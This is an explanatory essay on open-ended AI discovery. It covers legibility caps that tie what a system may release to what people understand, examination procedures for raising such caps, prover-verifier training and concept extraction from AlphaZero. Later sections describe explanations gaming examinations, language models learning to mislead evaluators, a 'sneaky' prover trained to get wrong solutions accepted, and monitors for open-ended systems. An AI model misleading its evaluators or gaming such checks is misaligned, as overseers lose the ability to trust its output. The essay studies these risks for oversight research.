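# Expanding human understanding to keep pace with open-ended discovery

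## Open-ended discovery and the limit of what people understand

A process is open-ended if it keeps producing new and interesting things indefinitely. Biological evolution is the standard example, and human science and technology are another. The term "open-endedness" became prominent in the study of artificial life, where researchers try to build simulated worlds in which creatures evolve. AI researchers adopted it later, partly because most of their own systems aren't open-ended. A program that learns one game or fits one body of data gets better at that task and then levels off. An open-ended AI system would keep finding theorems, molecules, designs or strategies, building on its earlier discoveries.

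Whether an open-ended discovery system is useful or safe for people depends partly on how well they can understand its results. It may find results faster than people can absorb them, and some may be beyond anyone's understanding. One proposal for staying in control is to limit the system to results people can understand, and to raise that limit as they learn. This requires clear definitions of "new", "learn" and "understand". Researchers have defined novelty and learnability exactly, but understanding is harder to define.

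### A definition with an observer in it

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines open-endedness in terms of an observer. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, which can be anything it outputs, such as a way of playing Go, an aircraft design or a scientific paper. The observer, who may be a person, a group or another program, forms a model of the artifacts as they arrive. At any time *t*, the observer can use that model to predict an artifact that will arrive at a later time *T*. A loss, ℓ(*t*, *T*), measures how wrong the prediction is.

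The system has to meet two conditions. For *novelty*, freeze the observer's knowledge at time *t* and let the system run on. Whichever later artifact one picks, a still less predictable one must lie further ahead:

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

For *learnability*, fix the artifact instead and let the observer's history grow. The more of the earlier artifacts the observer has seen, the better the prediction must be:

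$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

(𝔼 is the average over any randomness in the system.) A system is open-ended for that observer if it satisfies both conditions.

Hughes and colleagues give the example of a research laboratory (the system), its papers (the artifacts), and a research student at a different laboratory (the observer). The papers are novel in the sense that a student who knows only Newtonian mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict, quantum mechanics more surprising, and present-day particle physics far out of reach. The sequence is learnable if reading the earlier papers helps the student guess what the current one contains, and citations exist partly to give readers this help. The student finds some features of a paper interesting, such as a new method, and ignores others, such as the font. The formal version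 replaces the vague word "interesting" with a loss function, which determines which features of an artifact count.

A system that meets only one of these conditions can be dull. A television showing random static is learnable, since the viewer soon works out the statistics of the noise, but then it stops being surprising. A television that occasionally switches to an arbitrary new kind of noise keeps surprising the viewer, but the earlier kinds don't help predict the next one.

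Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that an endless supply of learnable trivia would pass both tests, even if the system never got better at anything. They propose measuring useful information instead. The *bit-equivalent* of a level of reward is the least information about the environment that an agent needs to choose an action that earns that reward. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can keep the bit-equivalent of its rewards growing in proportion to time. A row of 1,000 slot machines is not open-ended, because identifying the best machine never takes more than about ten bits, however long the agent plays. An environment with endlessly many independent components, some helpful and most harmful, does qualify, since there is always another component worth learning about.

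Experimental evidence also suggests that novelty by itself is easy to produce. In the simulation *TerraLingua* (2026), agents built on language models leave written artifacts for one another. Two of the experimental conditions that produced more highly novel artifacts also produced simpler ones, scoring 0.63 and 0.60 on a combined measure of complexity, compared with 0.68 for the standard set-up. Much of the extra novelty was noise that later artifacts did not build on.

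The definition by Hughes and colleagues is still better suited to a question about human understanding, since Zhu and Van Roy's version includes an agent and an environment but no observer. The objection is worth keeping in mind, though, because it means that falling behind an open-ended system is a loss only where the system's output was worth following.

### When the observer is a person

Since the definition is relative to an observer, the same system can be open-ended for one observer and not for another. Hughes and colleagues picture a machine that designs aircraft. It is open-ended for an engineering student, who finds the designs both new and instructive. It is not open-ended for a mouse, which might find every design new but can't learn from any of them, or for an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace, who understands the designs but has seen them all before.

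Open-endedness can therefore end either because the system stops producing novelty or because the observer can no longer learn from it. AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated world with 25 billion task variants, kept showing observers new abilities for about a month of training and then began to level off. A person who reads Wikipedia articles in a sensible order, each a little harder than the last, eventually reaches the second limit. Their memory fills up and the early articles fade, and a reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will get little from the article on the chain rule. Learnability fails because a longer history no longer helps, even though Wikipedia hasn't changed. An average Go player reaches a similar limit when following the training of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games by playing against itself. Past some point, the program's style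 is so odd that the player cannot use it to play better, while a professional still can.

Hughes and colleagues conclude that a system stays open-ended only while it can "educate" its observers. Output that no person can learn from is no longer open-ended for people, even if another machine can still learn from it. They expect people to reach this point, though a superhuman system with a larger memory may still find its own output novel and learnable. This is why they treat human observers as the most important ones for safety.

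The "learnable" condition is about prediction, and people can predict a thing without understanding it. Someone who has watched thousands of computer chess games may get better at guessing the computer's next move and still have no idea what the move is for. Learnability in the formal sense is therefore a weak requirement, and a system could meet it even if its observers didn't understand most of what they would want to know.

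### The legibility cap and the understanding gap

In AI safety, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies the word "legibility" to the decisions of AI agents. An agent's deployers, operators and users should be able to understand its plans and its choice of tools, not merely reconstruct its actions from a log. Matthew Carter, a computational biologist, applies the word to results, which is the sense used here. His *The Legibility Problem* (2026) describes the risk that AI systems will produce scientific knowledge in concepts that do not map onto human ones. He separates this from mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. A laboratory could fully understand a network's internals and still not understand the theory it produced.

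*Legibility cap* is a working label, not an established term, for a limit on what a system may produce or act on, set by what named people can understand. The closest published proposal is the "artifact complexity budget" in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025), which adopts Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness and examines what it means for safety. Such a budget limits how fast, or how far, each artifact may depart from the one before, so that oversight can keep pace. Unlike a legibility cap, it would still allow a long run of small steps to end up far beyond anything people understand, unless somebody makes sure that people have understood each step before the system takes the next.

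The case for a cap is that people can judge and endorse only what they understand. Hughes and colleagues argue that to oversee an open-ended system, the humans who guide it need at least a partial understanding of the significance of what it makes. Someone who approves a result without that understanding is relying on the system's record. This is mostly harmless in chess, where the record is long and a bad move loses only a game. An open-ended system's record is a poorer guide, because its later artifacts, being novel, will differ from the ones that earned its reputation. Sheth and colleagues express this worry formally. An observer at time *t* can estimate that an artifact's risk is below some threshold ε, but later artifacts can still exceed ε, so no single inspection certifies the process. According to *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026), a system's ability to extend its own standards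 of evaluation makes it both open-ended and hard to constrain.

A cap shuts out useful results. A strict one would have excluded metformin, a diabetes drug that people have taken for over 70 years without a full explanation of how it works.

Carter, who supplies the example, argues against slowing down. He thinks some loss of legibility may be unavoidable if AI systems are to make real breakthroughs. He proposes helping people catch up with archives for machine findings, systems designed to explain rather than discover, and a "translation layer" between human and machine science. He worries most that discoveries could be wasted, buried in output that no laboratory, clinic or regulator can parse. His essay is a forecast that argues mainly from chess and the history of scientific revolutions, though he grants that science is much more complicated than chess. He and the defender of a cap both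 want human understanding to grow, but they disagree about whether AI discovery should be slowed until it catches up.

Stating that disagreement precisely requires a few definitions. The *machine frontier* is the most advanced set of results that AI systems have found, whether or not anyone understands them. The *human-legible frontier* is the most advanced set that at least some people understand well enough to explain and use. The distance between them is the *understanding gap*. A cap closes the gap by holding back the machine frontier, at least for the results that the system may release or act on. Carter's archives and translators would narrow it by advancing the human-legible frontier.

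Whether the gap between what AI systems have discovered and what people understand is growing depends on how it is measured, so a claim that it is growing means little unless it specifies the measure. Suppose that AI systems have found 100 results in some field and that people understand 60 of them. A year later, the figures are 1,000 and 900. The number of results people don't understand has grown from 40 to 100, but as a share of everything found, it has shrunk from 40% to 10%. If people learn the results in the order they were found, the gap can also be measured by how long ago AI systems had found only what people understand now, which might be a few hours or ten years.

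The formal definition of open-endedness does not settle the matter either, as two invented loss functions show. If ℓ(*t*, *T*) = *T* − *t*, both conditions hold, and an observer who has seen every artifact up to the latest always has a loss of 1 on the next. If ℓ(*t*, *T*) = *T* − *t*/2, both conditions still hold, but the same observer's loss on artifact number *T* is (*T* + 1)/2, which grows without limit. A system can therefore meet the formal definition for human observers even though they are less prepared for each new result than they were for the last.

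### Four degrees of understanding

So far "understand" has carried a good deal of weight without a definition. Chess is a convenient place to take it apart, because machines there have been stronger than any human for a long time. Carter reports that top engines often play in a way "too far past the human frontier" for people to follow fully. Imagine that an engine recommends a quiet move with a rook in the middle of a game, and that no grandmaster can explain it. What do the grandmasters have, and what do they lack? There are four things they might have:

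1. *Knowing that the result is true.* The engine rates the move best, and engines of this strength are very rarely wrong about such things. The grounds can be a track record, as here, or an experiment, or a formal proof, which is a proof in a language that lets a program check every step. Someone who has never read a line of such a proof can still know that the theorem holds, and some of the proofs that AI systems found in 2026 put mathematicians in that position.
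2. *Following each step.* The grandmasters play through the engine's main line, reply by reply, and see that every move is legal and that the obvious alternatives lose something.
3. *Grasping why it holds.* Somebody can state the point of the move more briefly than by reciting the line, and can say which features of the position it depends on and what change would spoil it.
4. *Being able to extend it.* A week later, in a different position that no engine has analysed for them, the grandmasters find a move that works by the same idea.

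With the unexplained rook move, the grandmasters have reached the second degree and gone no further. Carter says people usually trust engines because the engines are better players, even when their decisions make no sense. Jan Gustafsson, a German grandmaster and trainer quoted by TechSpot, calls relying on the engine uncritically "hitting spacebar", after the key that makes it play its top move. A player who prepares this way has a stock of correct moves but no engine to consult when the opponent plays something else.

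People can have some degrees of understanding without others, even in a very small part of chess. In the early 1980s Ken Thompson, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, had a computer work backwards from every possible checkmate in the ending of king and queen against king and rook. The resulting database covered 1.9 million positions and plays the ending perfectly. The longest win takes 31 moves. In *How God plays chess*, Friedel (2018) recalls that he and Thompson invited strong players to win with the queen against the database. They said it was easy, and failed again and again. Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov also failed, in a hurried attempt in a press room. All of these players knew that the side with the queen was winning, and any of them could have replayed the database's moves one by one. Then Peter Leko, a 14-year-old staying at Friedel's house, tried it and also failed. He lay awake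 working it out in his head, and by breakfast he had gone from the first degree of understanding to the fourth and beat the database with flawless play.

This anecdote is about one very gifted boy, and Friedel, who co-founded a company that sells chess databases, tells it with some relish. Still, it shows that a person can close a gap of this kind with no help from the machine beyond the chance to play against it. Friedel is far less hopeful about larger endings. Databases now cover every position with up to seven pieces, and he calls their play "completely incomprehensible". The method is the same as in Thompson's ending and the results are just as certain, but with three more pieces, people no longer get past the second degree.

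The third degree is the easiest to fake. Chess engines do not explain their moves in human terms. Large language models explain fluently, but TechSpot notes that when asked to justify a sequence of moves, they often give confident commentary that is wrong or invented. A listener can feel enlightened by such an explanation without learning anything new. The fourth degree is a better test, because a person who can handle a new case has learned something, however good or bad the explanation was. Researchers used this kind of test when they tried to teach grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero.

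How much a cap excludes depends largely on which degree of understanding it requires. At the first degree it would exclude very little, since a record or a certificate is enough. Metformin would pass at this degree, because trials can show that a drug works even when nobody can say how, but it would fail at the third. The argument that people can endorse only what they grasp seems to require at least the third degree, because a person who knows only that a theorem is true, or that a molecule binds, would have trouble foreseeing what else it makes possible.

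### One expert or a community

On the morning after Leko's night of thinking, one person in the house understood the ending. His understanding did not help Karpov or Kasparov. A single expert's understanding is fragile because the expert may make mistakes that nobody else can detect, be unable to explain the result, forget it or die. A community understands a result when its members can teach it to newcomers, catch one another's mistakes and build on the result after its discoverer is gone. A community can also understand things that no single member does. No one person knows the whole design of an airliner, but the engineers can together explain why each part is there.

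Hughes and colleagues allow the observer to be an individual or a group, such as a company or a government. They add that human technology stays open-ended for humans only because people compress what they know into a form that collective memory can hold. Forty volumes of correct reasoning that one specialist has mastered may therefore not count as collective understanding until someone has condensed them.

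A legibility cap therefore has to specify who must understand a result. If one specialist is enough, the cap is high but the check is weak, because it depends entirely on that person's competence and honesty. Requiring a whole profession to understand makes the check much stronger, but may take years. The human-legible frontier, as defined above, requires only that "some people" understand, so it tracks what the best-informed few understand. Society will usually be able to use a result only some time later, because Carter's laboratories, clinics and regulators have to understand it too.

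## Raising the limit in steps as people learn

A fixed legibility cap would eventually stop a system from showing people anything new, so the cap has to rise as people learn, and somebody has to decide when. Hughes and colleagues write that an open-ended system should "bring human observers along with it", and they suggest favouring designs whose goal is to teach. They do not say how to check that the observers have kept up.

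An examination is the obvious way to check what people have learned. This procedure is a sketch that combines suggestions from several researchers. Neither Hughes and colleagues nor Sheth and colleagues set out such a schedule in full or describe a laboratory that uses one.

### The procedure and an invented example

1. The system puts forward a result slightly beyond the present cap.
2. A person or another program writes an explanation of it.
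3. A panel of named people studies the explanation for a fixed time, with any help they like, including AI tutors.
4. The panel sits an examination without AI help, on cases that the explanation did not cover.
5. If enough members pass, the cap rises, and the system may release the result or act on it. If too few pass, the cap stays where it is until a better explanation or a smaller step succeeds.

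In a hypothetical example, an AI system writes rules for running an electricity grid. Each rule determines which lines to disconnect when others overload, and the more conditions interact in a rule, the harder it is to understand. Engineers have mastered rules with up to six interacting conditions, so that is the cap. The system proposes a rule with seven, which prevents more blackouts in simulation.

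Twenty engineers study a written explanation for two weeks. Each then gets ten new overloads and, for each one, has to predict which lines the rule will disconnect and name a change that would alter the outcome. Eight right answers is a pass, and the cap rises if at least 15 engineers pass. Only 11 do. A second explanation focuses on the interaction that most of them got wrong, and 17 of a new panel of 20 pass after studying it for two weeks. Six weeks later the same panel is tested on new cases, 15 pass, and the cap rises to seven. The step has taken about ten weeks, so at this pace the cap would rise by five levels a year. Meanwhile the system may have found rules with 30 conditions, which are kept in an archive.

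The examiners in this example can get an answer key without understanding the rule, by running it in a simulator and seeing which lines it disconnects. In mathematics, a program can similarly check whether a panel member's own extension of a theorem is correct, if somebody writes it out formally. A new theory of inflation has no such key. Its examiners would have to understand the theory before the panel did, or mark the papers with answers from the system that proposed it. The procedure is therefore much easier to defend in fields where people can check an answer without understanding it.

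### Choosing the step and the panel

"Slightly beyond the cap" needs a measure. A small change to an artifact often requires the observer to learn only a little. Hughes and colleagues give the example of POET, a program that evolves obstacle courses together with the simulated agents that cross them. Each new course differs slightly from its parent, so someone who has seen the earlier courses has a good idea of what the next will be like. But the number of changes can be a misleading measure, because a seventh condition in a grid rule might reverse the effect of the other six. It would be safer to test the panel both before and after it studies the explanation. If the engineers can already predict seven cases out of ten, the step is small, and if they do no better than guessing, it may be too large. The first test also shows what the panel already knew, so that knowledge isn't attributed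 to the explanation.

The choice between one expert and a panel is partly statistical, because a panel of 20 is much better at telling good explanations from bad ones. Suppose a poor explanation gets only 60% of engineers to the standard. If the cap depends on one engineer picked at random, it will rise 60% of the time. If it depends on at least 15 of 20 engineers passing, it will rise only about 13% of the time. An explanation that works for 90% of engineers would get through the same panel 99% of the time.

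Those figures assume that the engineers succeed or fail independently, which is doubtful if all 20 read the same text, because any important exception it leaves out is missing for all of them. Giving each half of the panel a different explanation would help, as would finding out why some engineers failed. The three who failed in the example may have been slow, or they may have noticed that the explanation was wrong.

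Repeated attempts can also produce a pass by chance. If a laboratory keeps offering explanations that work for only 60% of engineers, each to a fresh panel, the chance that at least one of five panels will pass is about 49%. The number of attempts has to count against the result, and the laboratory should announce the pass mark and the rules for retakes in advance. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, recommends preregistration, in which scientists commit to their hypotheses and methods before they see the data, as a way to expose gaps in their understanding. Preregistration would also suit an examination whose sponsor wants a particular outcome.

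Requiring everyone to understand the whole of a very large result may set a standard that human science doesn't meet either. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard describes papers with 20 authors in which each author understands one part and nobody understands the whole. A panel could divide a large result in the same way. It would then need several people for each part, and questions about how the parts fit together, because every specialist could miss an error there.

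The right pass mark depends on why people need to understand. One alert person may be enough to catch a mistake, so a well-argued objection should stop the process even if the other 19 people have passed. But a grid operator on night duty has to understand the rule, and a 75% pass rate across the profession would leave a quarter of night shifts without an operator who does.

### What the examination should ask

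An examination can require any of the degrees of understanding described earlier, from knowing that a result is true to extending it. The physicist Mario Krenn and the philosopher Heather Champion (2026) describe a case where this choice would matter in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*. Krenn and two colleagues used AI to find more than a dozen designs for gravitational-wave detectors that are, at least in theory, more sensitive than existing ones. The physicists could calculate what the designs would do, by hand and with software, but after half a year of analysis they still could not say why the designs worked. The cap would have risen if the examination had tested calculation, but not if it had tested the underlying idea.

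Krenn and Champion also take a usable standard from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, who hold that scientists understand a phenomenon when they have an intelligible theory of it and can recognise the theory's characteristic consequences without exact calculation. An examiner could easily test this by giving a candidate a new case, a few minutes and no computer, and asking what will happen and roughly why. Someone who has only memorised the explanation or can only follow the arithmetic will struggle.

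The standard has already influenced the design of a discovery program. Krenn's group built Theseus, which represents quantum-optics experiments as graphs and then removes every part a solution doesn't need. When Theseus solved a problem about entangling qubits, the simplest quantum systems, the researchers saw at once why the solution worked and extended it to more complex systems themselves. An earlier computer-designed experiment had taken them weeks to understand. This is the group's account of its own tool, but it suggests that the form in which a system delivers a result can affect how quickly people learn from it.

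Krenn and Champion want to go further and make understanding something a program can calculate and maximise. This is difficult because the phrase "without exact calculation" is hard to apply to an algorithm. They have therefore recast the standard as a test, related to the Turing test, in which a system shows its understanding by what it can teach. They concede that this test doesn't scale. They also imagine a "Teacher AI" that explains machine discoveries, sets exercises and tracks its students' progress, though they have seen no practical effort to build one. If somebody found a computable stand-in for understanding, a discovery system could search for results people are likely to grasp, and panels would waste less time. But the system could also exploit this score, so the examination by people would still be necessary.

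The wording of the questions matters as well. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that "How does this work?" is ambiguous. Someone who asks it while pairing a phone with a speaker wants instructions, not an account of short-range radio. People can mistake knowing how to operate a device for knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. An engineer who can switch the seven-condition rule on and off, and knows when the manual recommends it, may sincerely answer "yes" when asked whether they understand how it works, even if they only know how to use it.

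Delayed tests guard against cramming, but unlike a single examination, they raise the question of whether the cap can fall. People forget and retire, and each new level adds to what the panel has to remember. If a later panel fails on rules with seven conditions, the cap should in principle go back to six. But by then the grid may have depended on a seven-condition rule for years, and the operator would have to retire a rule that works or keep running one that the staff no longer understand. Keeping the rule would be tempting, but a cap that can only rise will gradually come to reflect what people used to understand.

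### Why people cannot just be asked

Psychologists have good evidence that panel members would overrate their understanding if simply asked about it, although asking would be much easier. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil had people rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood how 48 things such as zippers and can openers worked. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. *Understanding, fast and shallow* reports that people claimed more understanding before they tried to explain than afterwards. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts, stories or procedures, and other researchers have since found it in experts as well as novices.

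Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, describes ordinary people's explanations as coarse and full of gaps, and notes recent views that professional scientists may not be so different. A panel of specialists would therefore need testing too. Good teaching materials don't remove the problem and may add to it. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* notes that learners seem especially prone to overrate their understanding just after someone explains something to them. They follow what they can see happening and assume they also understand the mechanism underneath. The panel in step 3 would be in the same position.

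*Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) argues that AI makes the illusion easier to fall into. People can mistake other people's understanding for their own. In one experiment, participants rated their own understanding of a phenomenon higher after learning that scientists understood it, although they had learned nothing about the phenomenon itself. Other studies found the same kind of overestimate in people who had searched the internet for explanations and in students who had answered test questions with AI assistance. This is the best reason for banning AI help in step 4, since neither the candidate nor the examiner could otherwise easily tell whether an answer reflects the candidate's knowledge or the AI's.

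Messeri and Crockett describe two further illusions that an examination does little to counter. One is the belief that researchers are exploring every possible hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit their AI tools. The other is the belief that the tools have no point of view, or represent every point of view. The grid engineers might master every rule the system proposes and never notice that it proposes only rules that are easy to simulate. Putting cables underground might prevent more blackouts than any of those rules. They argue that better AI models will not cure these illusions, because the illusions arise from how scientists come to rely on the tools. Messeri and Crockett recommend teams whose members differ in training and background, and it would be sensible to choose a panel the same way.

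### Explanations that aim at the examination

The explanation could be misleading as well as unclear, because whoever writes it has a reason to want the panel to pass. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) distinguishes what the designer really wants, the *ideal objective*, from the *explicit incentives* that drive the search. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dirt can puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt forever. The ideal objective of the procedure above is for people to understand, but its explicit incentive is to get them to pass.

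A program that learns from many panels could find the difference without anyone intending it. Suppose the seven-condition rule nearly always disconnects the most heavily loaded northern line. Engineers who are taught this shortcut will get excellent marks on an exam of typical cases, but they will be wrong in the rare storm when the seventh condition matters, which is when they most need to be right. The examiners should therefore write their questions after the explanation is finished, keep the questions from the system, and choose cases in which likely shortcuts give the wrong answer, which a simulator can help them find. The questions also have to change each time, since any fixed set will eventually shape the explanations.

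Persuasion is a more familiar danger. Sheth and colleagues note that language models may learn to mislead the people who evaluate them, and that in an open-ended system such errors could build on one another. Readers used to be able to judge a mathematical argument to some extent by how it was written. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, told Live Science that a terrible mathematician would also write terribly and emphasise the wrong things, but that AI "has broken that signal" because its arguments look convincing whether they are right or wrong. Tao thinks that requiring AI systems to write in a formally verified language would solve most of this problem in principle. Verification would establish whether the theorem is true, but the accompanying prose explaining why it holds would be as unreliable as before.

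As one defence, examiners could plant a subtle flaw in half of the explanations and require the panel to find it. A panel that accepts everything would then fail, even if it accepted the correct explanations for good reasons. Researchers at OpenAI built a training method based on this idea.

### Training a model to write for a weaker reader

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a language model on grade-school mathematics problems, rewarding it only for correct answers. The model became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and they ended up largely unintelligible. Human contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct, and they became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on.

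The proposed remedy is a game between two models. A large *prover* writes solutions, and a much smaller *verifier* scores how likely each one is to be correct. The prover receives a helpful or sneaky role at random. It earns reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role and with incorrect ones in the sneaky role. In each round, the researchers train a new verifier on right and wrong solutions from earlier provers, then train the prover against it. The next round's verifier then learns from the prover's latest misleading solutions.

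In the ideal outcome the solutions are *checkable*, which means that two conditions hold. Write π(*x*) for the helpful prover's solution to problem *x*, and *v* for the verifier's score, from 0 to 1. *Completeness* requires that the helpful prover is always right and always believed:

$$\forall x:\quad \mathrm{correct}(x,\pi(x)) = v(x,\pi(x)) = 1$$

*Soundness* requires that no prover π′ of the same kind can get a wrong solution accepted:

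$$\forall \pi',\ \forall x:\quad \mathrm{correct}(x,\pi'(x)) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; v(x,\pi'(x)) = 0$$

Kirchner and colleagues prove that, for provers with unlimited abilities, these conditions hold exactly when the game is in an equilibrium where the verifier commits to its strategy first. Real models only approximate this.

Over the training rounds, contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although none of them had taken part in the training. By the end, these solutions were as legible as the untrained model's and much more often correct. The contractors also became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky prover's solutions, but the researchers warn that this part was a pilot study with design flaws. Writing for a small model seems to have made the helpful prover's solutions easier for people to check.

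Training for legibility reduced accuracy. Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that the helpful prover in the earlier experiment reached about 60% accuracy, compared with about 80% for the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the *legibility tax*. The results also depended on the gap in computing power between the two models. The method worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions were poor. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues cannot rule out that the method would have worked in these extreme cases with better settings. If the pattern is real, a reader can be too weak to serve as a check, which would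 be a reason to raise the limit in small steps.

Kim and Lee try to avoid the tax by dividing the work. A *solver* trains only to get the right answer, and a separate *translator* rewrites its solution in a form that a small verifier can check, without changing the answer. In their test, the solver scored 57.0% and the translated solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a version of the original method. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the older method had no room to reason before writing its proof, which could explain part of the gap. They used small, old models and ran no tests with people, so they have shown that translation preserved accuracy, but not that it helps human readers.

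The division of labour fits the procedure well, because step 2 also leaves the explanation to a separate writer. But when the solver is wrong, a translator that has to defend the solver's answer will be defending an error. Kim and Lee reversed the translator's reward in such cases, which they could do because they had the correct answer to every problem. Kirchner and colleagues also relied on known answers. For a new discovery, no correct answer is available unless a simulator or proof checker can supply one.

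Both experiments concern checking, which is only the second of the four degrees of understanding. Kirchner and colleagues state that legibility in their sense lets a reader verify a solution while ignoring how the model reached it. Their contractors could also have solved the grade-school problems without help. Neither experiment addresses whether a model can learn to write so that experts grasp an idea they could not have found themselves.

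### What open-endedness researchers propose

Researchers who work on open-ended systems have been cautious about recommending controls. Ecoffet and colleagues offer "few confident recommendations" because they regard the problem as complex and little studied. They compare the designer of an open-ended system to the regulator of an economy, who sets incentives but cannot specify the products. Their historical evidence is mixed. Breeders bred tame foxes in about 30 generations, so people can sometimes steer what an open-ended process has produced. But the cane toads that people released in Australia to control a pest failed to do so and did great ecological damage.

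Some of the research they call for would support a stepwise cap. They want automatic methods for interpreting newly invented designs, because analysing each one by hand could take far too much work. They also want people to guide the search, with models of human preferences standing in when this would take too much of people's time. A third proposal, *selective discovery*, aims to find good results without ever trying out a catastrophic one. In a simple benchmark, a program would have to find as many new behaviours as possible without once testing a robot that crashes into a wall.

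Selective discovery matters here because examinations are too slow to govern each step of a search. Sheth and colleagues report that FunSearch, a program that evolves computer code, needed about a million iterations to discover a useful new method for packing items into bins. At one examination a week, a panel would need some 19,000 years to approve them all. The cap can therefore apply only to what leaves the search, and the search itself needs other safeguards. Sheth and colleagues suggest exploring only near behaviours already known to be safe, and having lightweight monitors screen all output and pass doubtful cases to more capable supervisors.

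They also suggest oversight systems that evolve alongside the system they watch and may themselves be open-ended. Such systems might well catch more dangers than a human panel would. But if the overseer learns and the engineers do not, people will again have to trust a machine's record, this time the overseer's.

Sheth and colleagues do not want to restrict open-ended research in general, and they would allow more freedom in art and games than in drug discovery or robotics. But they argue that speed, novelty and safety cannot all be maximized at once. A stepwise cap gives up a good deal of speed, which is hard to sustain against competitors who give up none. Their example is OpenClaw, an AI agent that people adopted before safeguards had caught up. It reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days. Its public registry grew to more than 5,400 add-on skills, and a security audit of the registry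 found 512 vulnerabilities.

If one grid laboratory spends ten weeks on each step, a rival can sell the 30-condition rule immediately, and that rule may prevent more blackouts. The careful laboratory would lose customers, and the grid would run on a rule that nobody understands. Applying the cap to buyers would work better. A regulator could forbid grid operators to use any rule, whoever wrote it, until their own engineers had passed an examination on it. Medicine and aviation already have authorities that approve products before use, so a similar requirement is at least conceivable there. It would not restrict theorems, software or recipes for molecules that the owner of an uncapped system publishes.

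## Extracting concepts from machines and teaching them to people

People can learn from a machine's discoveries only if someone can extract them in a learnable form, and many of the strongest systems give no explanations. AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess, outputs a move and an estimate of who will win. Whatever else it has learned is stored in the connection strengths of a neural network, which people can't read directly. *Concept distillation* means extracting from a machine or its output a compact idea that people can learn and apply.

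In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's network for chess ideas that people might not have, then tried to teach these ideas to four grandmasters. The journal PNAS published the peer-reviewed version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, in 2025.

Schut and colleagues write H for human knowledge and M for machine knowledge. Most earlier work studied the overlap. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, for example, showed that many human chess concepts can be decoded from the network's internal states, although AlphaZero was not trained on human games. Schut and colleagues looked for the part of M that lies outside H. Their best-known example of such knowledge is move 37 in the second Go game between the program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, a move that surprised Lee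 and the commentators.

### A concept as a direction

When AlphaZero processes a position, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, the layer's *activations*. The list for layer 19 has 16,384 entries, so we can treat it as a point in a space with 16,384 dimensions, and a concept as a direction in that space. If *v* is the direction for "the king is exposed" and *z* is the list for some position, then their inner product *v*ᵀ*z*, found by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results, should be larger the more exposed the king is.

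With a known concept, people can label positions that have it and look for a direction that fits the labels. Nobody can label positions for a concept that nobody knows, so Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's choices instead. Before it moves, the program explores a tree of possible continuations, a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. It ends up with one preferred line of play and many inferior ones. If there is a reason for the preference, such as more active pieces, then that feature should be more strongly present along the preferred line than along the others. The concept is the solution of an optimisation problem:

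$$\min_v \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v^{\top}z_t^{+} \;\ge\; v^{\top}z_{t,j}^{-}\quad\text{for all } t\le T,\ j\le \tilde T$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ holds the activations *t* moves into the preferred line, and $z_{t,j}^{-}$ holds those of an inferior line that branches off at move *j*. *T* is the length of the line and $\tilde T$ the latest branching point. The quantity to minimise, $\lVert v\rVert_1$, is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of *v*. Keeping it small forces most entries to zero, which is how the researchers make a concept a minimal unit of knowledge with nothing irrelevant in it. (A vector of zeros would satisfy these inequalities trivially, so a working version has to exclude it, for example by demanding a small margin.)

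For plans that prevent something instead of bringing it about, the inequality is reversed. The researchers skipped pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since the choice between them might be arbitrary. Comparing the preferred line with inferior ones that branch off at several points adds constraints, which makes it less likely that the solution is noise or a mixture of unrelated ideas.

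To decide which layers to search, they fed AlphaZero's own games and grandmasters' games through the network and counted how many independent directions each set of activations spanned. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857. In layer 23, near the move choice, the counts were 6,771 and 6,544. The raw board positions spanned almost the same number, 728 for AlphaZero and 730 for the humans. AlphaZero's games therefore appear to occupy a few per cent more of the space in these layers, though a direction that human games never use might still mean nothing. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, report a similar pattern in a different chess network. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in the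 deeper ones.

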